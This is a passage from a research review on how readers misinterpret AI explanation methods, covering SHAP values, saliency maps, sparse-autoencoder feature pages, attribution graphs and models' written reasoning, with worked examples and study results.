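In the third stage, participants asked a chatbot their own questions, and it chose a suitable explanation for each. This made the right information easier to find, but earlier misreadings often persisted. After reading about feature importance, one participant still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another was confused when a global importance chart and the local one gave different rankings. The chatbot answered the new questions but did not explain why the earlier chart could not be used to answer them.

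The interviews provide only limited evidence against dashboards. The researchers report examples from particular participants but do not count how many errors the dashboard corrected. Participants had also already answered the questions from single charts, so they had opinions to defend when they saw the dashboard. Someone who saw the three explanations side by side from the start might have noticed their differences more easily.

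### The illusion of explanatory depth

After reading an explanation, people also draw the broader conclusion that they now understand the model. Psychologists have long known about this effect, which they call the illusion of explanatory depth: people overrate their understanding of things such as bicycles and tides, and often lower their ratings once they have to explain how these work. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people using SHAP values.

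Participants acted as private lenders on a website that showed 16 loan requests at a time in a table. A model of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Red and blue shading showed which values raised or lowered the estimate, and participants could hover over a cell to see its SHAP value. They could also load other requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

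Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice, once with 40 people recruited through a university mailing list and supervised by a moderator over video, and once with 107 crowd workers who had at least an undergraduate degree and worked alone. Most people in both groups reported little practical knowledge of AI. After each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing the effects of individual values and how features interact.

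| Rating after | Supervised (40 people) | Crowd workers (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall into, and in two they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers got 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9. Participants had learned something after exploring the explanations, since they got about one more question right than chance and their wrong answers were closer to the truth than guesses would be.

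By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The crowd workers' final average was below their rating from before they saw any SHAP values.

This last drop is weak evidence of an illusion specific to explanations, since a poor test result would make most people think less of their understanding. The classic sign of the illusion is a drop after people try to explain something but before they get any feedback. The supervised group clearly showed this drop, but the crowd workers' drop was small and not statistically significant. Chromik and colleagues suggest that writing an explanation corrects overconfidence only if people make an effort. The supervised group spent 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 for the crowd workers.

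Even when people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, they may not have discovered particular gaps in what they know. In three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, then reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Writing about a loan model could likewise make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

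The study also has no test scores from people who had not seen the SHAP values, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved predictions. People felt they understood more after using the explanations, but they scored little more than one correct answer above chance.

Six supervised participants thought aloud, and their remarks showed them building a picture of the model from single cases. They noticed a value with an unusually strong effect, tried changing it, and remembered the result as a rule. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and overlooked that another feature, such as gender, was also involved. Some assumed that each feature would push the risk steadily in one direction, and called the model illogical when they found a case where it did not. The same assumption makes a SHAP value look like advice about which way to change a feature.

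### Have practitioners made the same errors?

Practitioners have made some of these inferences. The closest parallels to reading scores as advice come from two studies. In the study by Collaris and colleagues, data scientists expected an importance score to include the effect of changing a feature. In the study by Naqvi and colleagues, an expert wondered whether a SHAP value was a slope. Neither study shows a practitioner acting on a score's sign as advice, but both found the underlying belief that a score describes what happens when a feature changes.

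Readers have also taken agreement between two sources as proof. The SHAP user in 2020 made this mistake when a test of means matched the chart, and so did the lay participant who checked ICE curves against SHAP.

The evidence for overconfidence among practitioners is more indirect. Participants in the 2020 contextual inquiry felt confident while missing most of the planted flaws, and the SHAP user who ended up wanting to recheck every answer lost confidence, much as Chromik's supervised group did. But Kaur and colleagues did not collect ratings before and after an explanation, so they did not test for the illusion itself.

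The evidence that people misread ICE curves and counterfactuals comes only from lay participants. The 2020 survey used neither type of explanation. Practitioners may be less prone to these misreadings, since anyone who has built models knows that features can interact and that curves can bend. They would still need to apply that knowledge to the chart, and Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi leave testing expert users to future work.

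## Why do natural readings of an importance score fail?

Natural readings of a SHAP value often fail because it depends on things the chart does not show, such as the person's other features, the group the software compares the person with, and how it fills in missing features. A reader who overlooks these can misread the value even when reasoning sensibly.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) analyses several such readings using the example of a doctor with a model that predicts chronic heart disease. One patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor might infer that similar patients have similar scores, that predicted risk rises with age if the scores do, or that the scores show what causes heart disease. Günther and colleagues have not tested whether doctors make these inferences. But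 the lay participants whom Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed made a closely related one when they used a score's sign to predict the effect of changing a feature.

### Similar people can have different scores

SHAP does not guarantee that similar people get similar scores, although most patients aged about 43 in the doctor's data have similar scores for age, between −0.3 and −0.1. The scores and the baseline add up to the model's output, so if the output jumps between two similar people, at least one score has to jump too. With a model trained on the altered census data, for example, 38-year-olds would get a high score for age and 39-year-olds a much lower one, and both scores would be correct.

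Even people of the same age can have different scores for age. Günther and colleagues show a patient whose 50 nearest neighbours include people of almost the same age, some with positive scores for age and some with negative ones. A waterfall plot for that patient would show one bar for age and none of this variation.

The software can also make scores vary. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that many explanation methods use randomly generated data, so two runs on the same patient may give different scores. A reader who sees two different scores therefore can't tell whether the model or the method caused the difference.

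### A rising plot can hide a falling prediction

In the doctor's dependence plot, 43-year-olds have negative scores for age and 53-year-olds have scores around zero. The plot shows only the scores for age, but the prediction is the sum of all the scores, and others may fall as age rises. So the natural reading, that the patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, may be wrong.

A made-up model shows how these readings can fail. It gives patients risk points based on two features, their age group and whether exercise brings on angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). The four combinations of these features are equally common among patients, so the average output is 5.5 points.

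| Model's output | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Without angina | 0 | 7 |
| With angina | 8 | 7 |

For a patient with angina, being older lowers the output by 1. Across all patients, it raises the output by 3 on average, from 4 to 7. SHAP weights these two effects equally, because it uses the patient's own effect when age comes after angina in the order and the average effect when age comes first. The score for age therefore rises by (−1 + 3)/2 = 1.

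| Patient with angina | Average output | Score for age | Score for angina | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5.5 | −0.5 | +3 | 8 |
| Older | 5.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 7 |

Among patients without angina, the score for age rises from −2.5 to +2.5. The whole dependence plot slopes upward, yet the prediction falls with age for half of the patients. Günther and colleagues found such a patient in their heart data. The scores for age seemed to rise among the patient's neighbours, but the prediction fell when the researchers raised the patient's age and kept everything else fixed.

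The natural reading is correct if the model is additive. Each score then depends only on its own feature, and the dependence plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with that feature. The reading is roughly correct wherever the model is nearly additive among similar patients, as it was for another patient in the same study. Vertical scatter in the plot is a warning sign, because different scores at the same age mean that age interacts with another feature.

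### A cause of the output may not be a cause of the disease

Heart disease causes angina, but a reader who sees angina's high score in the made-up model might conclude that angina causes heart disease. A drug that only stopped the pain would lower the predicted risk by changing what the doctor enters, but it would not improve the patient's arteries.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. The entered values cause the output, since changing them changes what the model calculates. SHAP describes this kind of cause and requires no knowledge of how the real characteristics affect each other. The paper also notes that the thing a model predicts may itself be the cause of those characteristics.

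SHAP's own documentation warns against assuming that tools like SHAP can identify what decision makers should change to get a different outcome. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, call this assumption tempting in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*.

### Two copies of a feature share the credit

The data may also contain the same information twice, as the census data in the 2020 study did with education. Suppose each year of education adds 0.4 to a linear model's output, and a person has 12 years where the average is 10. Education then raises this person's output by 0.8. If two columns both contain years of education, the model can split the weight of 0.4 between them in any way without changing any predictions.

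| Weight on each column | SHAP value of each column | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 and −0.2 | 1.2 and −0.4 | 0.8 |

In the first row, one column has all the weight and the other looks irrelevant. In the second row, education looks half as important as it is, and in the third, it seems to have both helped and hurt this person.

The training procedure determines which of these a practitioner sees. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of linear regression. Lasso tends to pick a few features from a group of similar ones, whereas elastic net spreads the weight among them. Switching from one to the other could change the importance chart a great deal while barely changing the predictions.

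### The score depends on the comparison

The education score of 0.8 also depends on the average of 10 years. Among people who average 14 years of education, the same person would get −0.8. Both scores are correct, but they compare the person with different groups. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an older man's risk of death, which one can explain relative to other older men instead of the whole population.

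Some versions of SHAP compare a person with a single set of reference values, often all zeros. This can make a score depend on how the data are coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that includes gender as a feature. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0 because it matches the reference value. If men are coded as 1, his gender gets −10. The model and its prediction for him are the same in both cases, but only the second chart suggests that being male lowered his prediction.

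Using average values as the reference solves this problem, but it makes the reference person half male and half female. Software therefore commonly compares the person with many real people and averages the results.

### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Interventional SHAP, the usual shortcut, fills in missing features with values from anyone in the data. Conditional SHAP uses values only from people who match the person whose prediction is being explained on the known features. If only weight is known, for example, it takes body mass index (BMI) from people of about the same weight.

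The difference matters when features are related. In the education example, conditional SHAP would give each column 0.4, however the model weights them. Each column determines the other, so whichever comes first in the order gets the full 0.8 and the other gets nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each averages 0.4. Even a column that the model ignores would get half the credit. Janzing and colleagues use a similar example to argue that only interventional SHAP is right.

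Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not BMI. Interventional SHAP gave BMI a score of zero, while conditional SHAP made it look important because BMI is related to features the model used. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a diabetes model in which seven of the ten features had no effect on the predictions, but conditional SHAP gave all seven non-zero scores.

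Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional SHAP can give importance to a feature the model's designers left out, so someone checking the model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses that feature. But these scores can also be useful, because they can reveal when a model without access to a person's ethnicity still depends on it through other features.

Conditional SHAP is also hard to calculate. If the software uses only exact matches in the data, and nobody else shares any of a person's values, every feature gets the same score. Any one value is enough to identify the person, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would be enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

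Interventional SHAP has the opposite weakness. It ignores the relationships between features, so it can run the model on combinations that no real person could have, such as a very low weight with a very high BMI. The training data contains no such combinations, but the model's outputs for them still affect the scores.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between versions a source of controversy. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they set each of a loan applicant's features to its average, one at a time, starting with the highest SHAP score. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked features by interventional scores. This result was almost inevitable, because for a linear model, a feature's interventional score is exactly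 the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

In the second experiment, the researchers took data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP ranked more of those 40 near the top than interventional SHAP did, because it gave some credit to useful genes that the lasso model had dropped in favour of similar ones. So interventional SHAP is better for debugging a model, but conditional SHAP may be better for finding promising variables to study.

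A practitioner may not know which version produced a chart, because SHAP methods for decision trees, for example, exist in both forms. The name "interventional" can also mislead, because it suggests a change in the real world, while the method changes only the numbers that enter the model. Chen, Covert and colleagues call these scores "marginal" to avoid that ambiguity.

### Missing units and changing scales

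An axis title such as "Shap value" omits the unit as well as the baseline. One SHAP user in the contextual inquiry by Kaur and colleagues complained that the numbers appeared on the plot "with no context for what they are".

Without a unit, a reader may not know what a score's sign means. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that explaining the same model's output as a probability, as log-odds or as a yes-or-no decision can change both the signs of the scores and which feature comes first. Suppose a one-feature model's outputs for four people are −6, 0, 2 and 2 in log-odds. The average is −0.5, so the person at 0 has a SHAP value of +0.5. As probabilities, the outputs are about 0, 0.5, 0.88 and 0.88, with an average of 0.57, so the same person has a SHAP value of −0.07. A reader who sees only the title "Shap value" cannot know whether the feature raised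 this person's log-odds above the average or lowered their probability below it.

Different axis ranges cause a simpler error. A bar for a score of 0.3 takes up most of an axis that ends at 0.4 but is tiny on one that ends at 3. The SHAP user who noticed the changing ranges in the 2020 study called them a "cardinal sin of visualization" and said the charts seemed designed for fast thinking, though every detail required slow thinking.

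Designers can fix titles and axis ranges fairly easily, and that would prevent some mistakes. But a perfectly labelled dependence plot would still slope upward, even though the angina patient's predicted risk falls with age.

### How readers fill the gaps

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, suggest why readers draw conclusions from incomplete information. People tend to understand a machine's behaviour much as they understand a person's. They want to know what in the situation influenced the machine, how it interpreted the situation, and what would have made it act differently. If an explanation leaves one of these out, people may guess it.

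An importance score shows which word mattered to a model's output, but not how the model would respond to other words. Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a tool marks "Mexican" as important. One reader might think the model is responding to a country and would react differently to "Indian". Another might think it is responding to a type of food and would react differently to "fish". The score is compatible with both readings.

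The same idea fits the doctor's error. The score of −0.22 compares a 43-year-old with patients in general, but the chart does not show that comparison. The doctor is thinking about the patient's future, so the natural comparison is with the same patient at 53.

Jacovi and colleagues support their account with earlier psychological research and examples, but they did not test how people read these explanations. Another weakness is that they count an explanation as successful if the reader's mental model is coherent, meaning that new observations do not contradict it. By that standard, the chart succeeded for the SHAP user in 2020 whose test of means agreed with it, even though this user missed the planted error.

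Bove and colleagues instead sort failures by where they arise. The table pairs each type with a case that fits it.

| Type of failure | Side | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | System | The prediction is wrong, or the explanation doesn't match the model | A chart for a patient whom the model misdiagnoses |
| Competing | System | Parts of one explanation conflict | Two education columns with opposite signs |
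| Unstable | System | Similar people get different explanations | The scores for ages 38 and 39 |
| Incompatible | System | Two methods disagree | BMI scores zero in one version of SHAP but not the other |
| Mismatch | User | The explanation has the wrong form for the question | A reader wants to know what to change but gets importance scores |
| Counterintuitive | User | The explanation conflicts with expert knowledge | A small capital gain lowers the predicted chance of a high income |
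| Biased inference | User | A cognitive bias distorts the reading | A reader overrates their own understanding |

The typology helps with diagnosis because it discourages people from blaming every problem on the reader or the software. Bove and colleagues add that some failures come from a poor fit between parts that each work properly. For instance, instability may arise because the model changes abruptly while the user expects similar people to get similar results.

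The rising-plot error seems to be a failure of this kind, and it has no obvious place in the table. The explanation matches the model, so it is not misleading in their sense. Expecting a rising curve to mean a rising prediction is hardly a cognitive bias, since most charts work that way.

### Is SHAP at fault, or the way people use it?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that its scores are exact answers to a well-defined question, and that people misuse them to answer a different one. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that every version of SHAP satisfies the conditions in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, given its own way of filling in missing features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues say that each version is meaningful in its proper context.

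The defence is right that every score in the angina and education examples is calculated correctly. But the theorem does not determine how to fill in missing features, which group to compare with or which unit to use, and each of these choices can change the scores. The theorem still shows how to divide the credit once someone has made those choices, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". However, a practitioner can't justify a particular chart by citing the theorem alone.

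The theorem's conditions are also easy to misunderstand. A reader who learns that irrelevant features score zero will probably take "irrelevant" to mean that the model ignores them. In conditional SHAP, the word means that knowing the feature never changes the expected output. The model ignored BMI, but knowing BMI still changed the expected output.

Blaming users is reasonable only if they could have known better. Even after a tutorial that explained the charts, few participants in the 2020 study could describe the score axis. Choosing a different version of SHAP might not help much, since none of the eight that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested reliably improved people's decisions.

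Even a reader who knows the definition perfectly can learn only so much from a score. Günther and colleagues cite a mathematical result that SHAP values are uninformative about a model's behaviour without some assumption about the model, for example that its scores are stable among similar people. Roughly, a sufficiently complex model could give this patient the same scores and still make almost any predictions for similar patients. The doctor could not infer those predictions from the −0.22 and would have to check them directly.

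## Do heat maps, highlighted text and language-model tools fare better?

People don't read heat maps and highlighted text much more reliably than they read charts. Almost nobody has checked how reliably people read the results of newer tools for looking inside language models.

A test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model, for example by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how much the output changes. A test of understanding checks whether readers draw true conclusions from the explanation. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. SHAP values can be exact even when most readers misdescribe them. Conversely, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, earlier research found that heat maps often look similar whether or not the model has learned anything, so even someone who read them correctly would learn little.

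### Heat maps over images

A saliency map is a heat map that marks the parts of an image or text that a method scores as important to the output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether such maps help people predict what an image classifier will do. Sixty-four people with a technical background predicted whether the classifier would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. With each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones and the classifier's answers for them. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for those 12.

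People with heat maps predicted 60.7% of the classifier's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them, a barely statistically significant difference. Participants did well (79.4%) when the classifier correctly found the animal, but badly when it reported an animal that was not there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who predicted that answer every time would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known this proportion, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

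The maps did change what people noticed. When people were asked what the classifier responded to, features that a map can highlight, such as legs or a tail, made up an average of 84% of the answers from those with maps. The average was 55% for those without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. But a heat map cannot mark the brightness of a whole photograph. When the classifier misses a horse, the map is also nearly blank, so it helps least with the errors that people found hardest to predict.

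### Images that activate one unit

Other tools explain a single unit inside a network instead of a single prediction. They show images that strongly activate the unit, either real photographs or synthetic images that an algorithm adjusts to maximize the unit's response. Synthetic images were supposed to isolate the cause of the response. For example, a photograph of a dog contains both eyes and a face, while a synthetic image might contain only eyes.

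Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. Crowd workers saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. They were right 60% of the time with no explanatory images, 67% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with other kinds, including real photographs. Always choosing the copy with the main object still visible would have been right about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people did better on this kind of task with a newer type of synthetic image than with the older one.

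A larger study shows that the most extreme examples reveal little about a unit's ordinary behaviour. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models. Participants saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time, but the new photographs were also extreme cases. When the researchers made the new photographs slightly less extreme, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance.

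Even the 80% is partly due to the test's design. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones, which contain almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, when guessing would give 50%. They could rule out the photograph that looked like the weakly activating examples without knowing what the unit responds to.

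Colin and colleagues therefore asked people to click on the part of a new photograph that would activate the model, or to describe in words what the examples had in common. Click scores for the six models tested ranged from 71 to 86, where guessing gives 50. People's confidence did not reliably match these scores, as they were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score.

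### Highlighted text

A saliency map for text usually colours each word more strongly the more important it was to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether anything besides the colour affects how important a word seems. Fifty crowd workers each read 150 short sentences from reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. The researchers assigned the colours at random, so long words were no more likely to have strong colours than short ones.

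Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured box. They were higher for strongly positive or negative words, and lower in long sentences. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would be important, which mixed their own idea of what should matter with the importance shown by the tool.

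Word length also affected ratings among 25 German speakers and among 60 people who saw scores from a real explanation method. The other effects were less consistent. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again with SHAP values on Wikipedia sentences, and found that neighbouring words also affect ratings. None of these studies shows how often the bias leads to a wrong conclusion, because no colour has a single correct rating from 1 to 7. The bias probably matters most when two words have similar scores.

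### What a feature page shows

Many tools for language models come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token again and again. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Single numbers in the list often have no clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of simpler parts:

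$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for one token and $b$ is a constant. Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern that the autoencoder learned, and $a_i$ is its activation, the amount of that pattern present at this token. An autoencoder may have millions of patterns, but only a few have an activation above zero at any one token. Researchers call each pattern a feature, but "internal feature" is clearer because it distinguishes the pattern from an input such as age.

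A feature page describes one internal feature. Software typically produces it in four steps:

1. It runs the language model on a large collection of text and records the activation at every token.
2. It selects the passages with the highest activations. The pages in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, show 15 passages of 16 tokens each, with the activating token highlighted.
3. A language model reads some of these passages and writes a short label, such as "plural nouns".
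4. A language model uses the label to predict the activations in other passages. The closer the predictions are to the real values, the higher the label's score.

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many such pages. Each shows a label above a column of passages that fit it. Readers will naturally conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model has a detector for whatever the label names. They may also wrongly assume that the detector is active whenever that thing appears, or that it makes the model act accordingly.

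### One meaning here, another there

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly depend on the text collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined a single neuron in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the neuron and missed the others.

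Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the software had chosen each set.

| How the software chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest score in a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to mean anything. Random directions produced patterns as often as real neurons did because BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences change from one collection to the next. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

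This display misled specialists. Bolukbasi and colleagues were looking for meaningful neurons, and in their pilot work with one collection, many neurons seemed to have clear meanings. Those meanings often disappeared when the researchers tried another collection.

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate mixed meanings, so a result about BERT's neurons may not fully apply to them. But they have a similar problem with random baselines. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, cites research in which labels scored about as well for autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights as for those trained on a trained one. A tidy page is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the labeled concept.

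### How accurate are the labels?

Labels are informative, though often less than they seem. In *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), a language model read a label and chose which of five passages the label described. The model was right between 37% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A fairly small model wrote the labels and made the choices, so a stronger one might do better. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that automatic labels are often too general or describe things that are not there.

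A label can score well even if the internal feature fails to respond to much of what the label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new passages intended to activate particular internal features. Eight of these features had labels that scored above 0.9 but responded to none of the new passages. Three of the eight may have failed to respond because the passages started abruptly with the relevant text. The other five suggest that an internal feature can be far narrower than its label.

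Many internal features can also share one label. McCann analysed 722 hand-labelled internal features from two language models and found only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. A label would still leave a reader with about seven candidate features on average. This overlap doesn't show up in the usual score, because if "plural nouns" predicts the activations of all 101 features well, each gets a high score.

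These figures probably overstate how often features share a label. The labels come from a project that studied how models match verbs to singular and plural subjects, so plural nouns were bound to be common. Each feature page also gives the feature's layer and number, so readers can still tell two pages apart. But someone who reports that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" makes it sound as if the model has only one.

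The label also describes only what activates an internal feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that such a label need not match any influence the feature has on the model's behaviour. In the formula above, the page shows when $a_i$ is large, but the effect on the output depends on the pattern $d_i$ and on what later layers do with it. For example, an internal feature that responds to questions about coffee might not make the model talk about coffee. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore also describes internal features by their effects on the output.

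### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how internal features combined to produce one prediction. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the graph's nodes as the tokens of the prompt, the active internal features and the candidates for the next token. Each arrow between nodes has a weight for how much one contributed to the other. If a model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome", one path might lead from "Colosseum" through a feature labeled "Italy" to "Rome".

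The user sees the result of several steps:

1. Researchers train a replacement model, in which more readable components imitate parts of the original. *WASD* (2026) describes it as an approximation of the original's behaviour.
2. Software runs the prompt and records which internal features are active, and where.
3. It calculates the weights of the arrows. To make this manageable, it holds attention fixed, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one token to another.
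4. It removes nodes and arrows that contribute little.
5. The user examines the remaining internal features, puts similar ones into groups and names the groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) calls the labelling labour-intensive and hands it to a language model.

The finished graph looks like a diagram of the model's reasoning, which invites several readings that the method does not support.

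| Natural reading | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The arrows show what the original model did | They show what the replacement model did, which may differ |
| Two nodes without an arrow between them are unconnected | The software may have removed a weak arrow |
| The graph explains why the model looked at "Colosseum" | The method holds attention fixed, so it leaves this out |
| The model answers all such questions this way | The graph covers a single prompt |
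| The "Italy" node stands for Italy | Its label can be as inaccurate as any on a feature page |
| Removing the source of a heavy arrow would have a large effect | The weight is a contribution, not the effect of a change |

The last reading resembles the mistake of treating a SHAP value as the effect of changing a feature. In a common version of the method, an arrow's weight is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. Suppose internal feature B is active only to the extent that A exceeds 2:

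$$B = \max(0, A - 2)$$

If A is 3, then B is 1, because the arrow from A to B has a weight of 3 and adding the constant of −2 gives 1. But removing A lowers B only from 1 to 0, so the effect of A is 1, not 3.

Researchers can guard against such errors by intervening, which means changing an internal feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph suggests. *ADAG* (2026) describes attribution as an approximation to such interventions that takes less computation, and the interface in *CLT-Forge* (2026) lets users run them from the graph. Interventions test whether the graph is faithful. They would also reveal a misread arrow, but only if the reader thought to run one.

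### Has anyone tested the researchers who use these tools?

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether researchers read feature pages or attribution graphs correctly. The failures in the table follow from how the method works, and nobody has measured how often users make them.

People who take part in this research mostly rate the tools or check a language model that will do the rating. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people judged whether internal features seemed to have a single meaning. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated how plausible some interpretations were. A plausible interpretation can still be wrong, as the song-title interpretation in Bolukbasi's study was.

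*C²R* (2026) comes closest to a comprehension test. Three people wrote explanations for 30 internal features and predicted their activations. GPT-5-mini made the same prediction as the human annotators 97.3% of the time, so the study relied on the model for the rest of its evaluation. Other studies use models instead of human readers. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), for example, has GPT-5.6-Terra choose which of two images activates an internal feature more, much the same task that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to crowd workers in 2023.

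A language model's success at this task shows that the explanation contains useful information, but not what a researcher would conclude from the same page or whether they would think to check a second text collection.

Lincroft and colleagues tested people without expertise, rather than researchers, on two other mechanistic tools. The logit lens shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. Activation patching copies an internal state from one prompt into another to see whether the output changes. The 61 participants used either PatchLens, which offers both tools, or Transformer Explainer, which teaches how a language model works. The groups' scores on a knowledge test afterwards did not detectably differ, but the study was too small to show that the two programs were equally good.

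Their earlier workshop provides more evidence of how people read the output. Thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens, which displays its results as a heat map of layers and tokens. They struggled to connect the heat map to the model, and were confused to find that the model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, not just the last. One student entered pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot". The word "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers, but the final prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student doubted that the result supported any general conclusion. The doubt was justified, because the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, not whether the model uses it, so the result doesn't show that the model considered and rejected a stereotype.

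Researchers know about this gap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks how to display a model's internals intuitively and how to build tools that help auditors. The gap matters because people still make the final judgements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that human judgement remains essential even though researchers have automated parts of the work.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

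Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special software. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) directly tested how well readers understand this reasoning by asking 80 people with university degrees which sentences in a text had influenced a later one.

The researchers used reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for school mathematics problems. To find the true influences, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the later sentence again. Let $q$ be the problem, $s_t$ the later sentence, and $s_{1:t-1}^{\neg c}$ the text before it without sentence $c$. Sentence $c$ influenced $s_t$ if the model $M$ now wrote something with a different meaning:

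$$M(q, s_{1:t-1}^{\neg c}) \not\approx s_t$$

The models always output their most probable next token, so the result did not depend on chance. Each of the 50 questions listed four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced a later sentence. Participants also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the one that influenced it.

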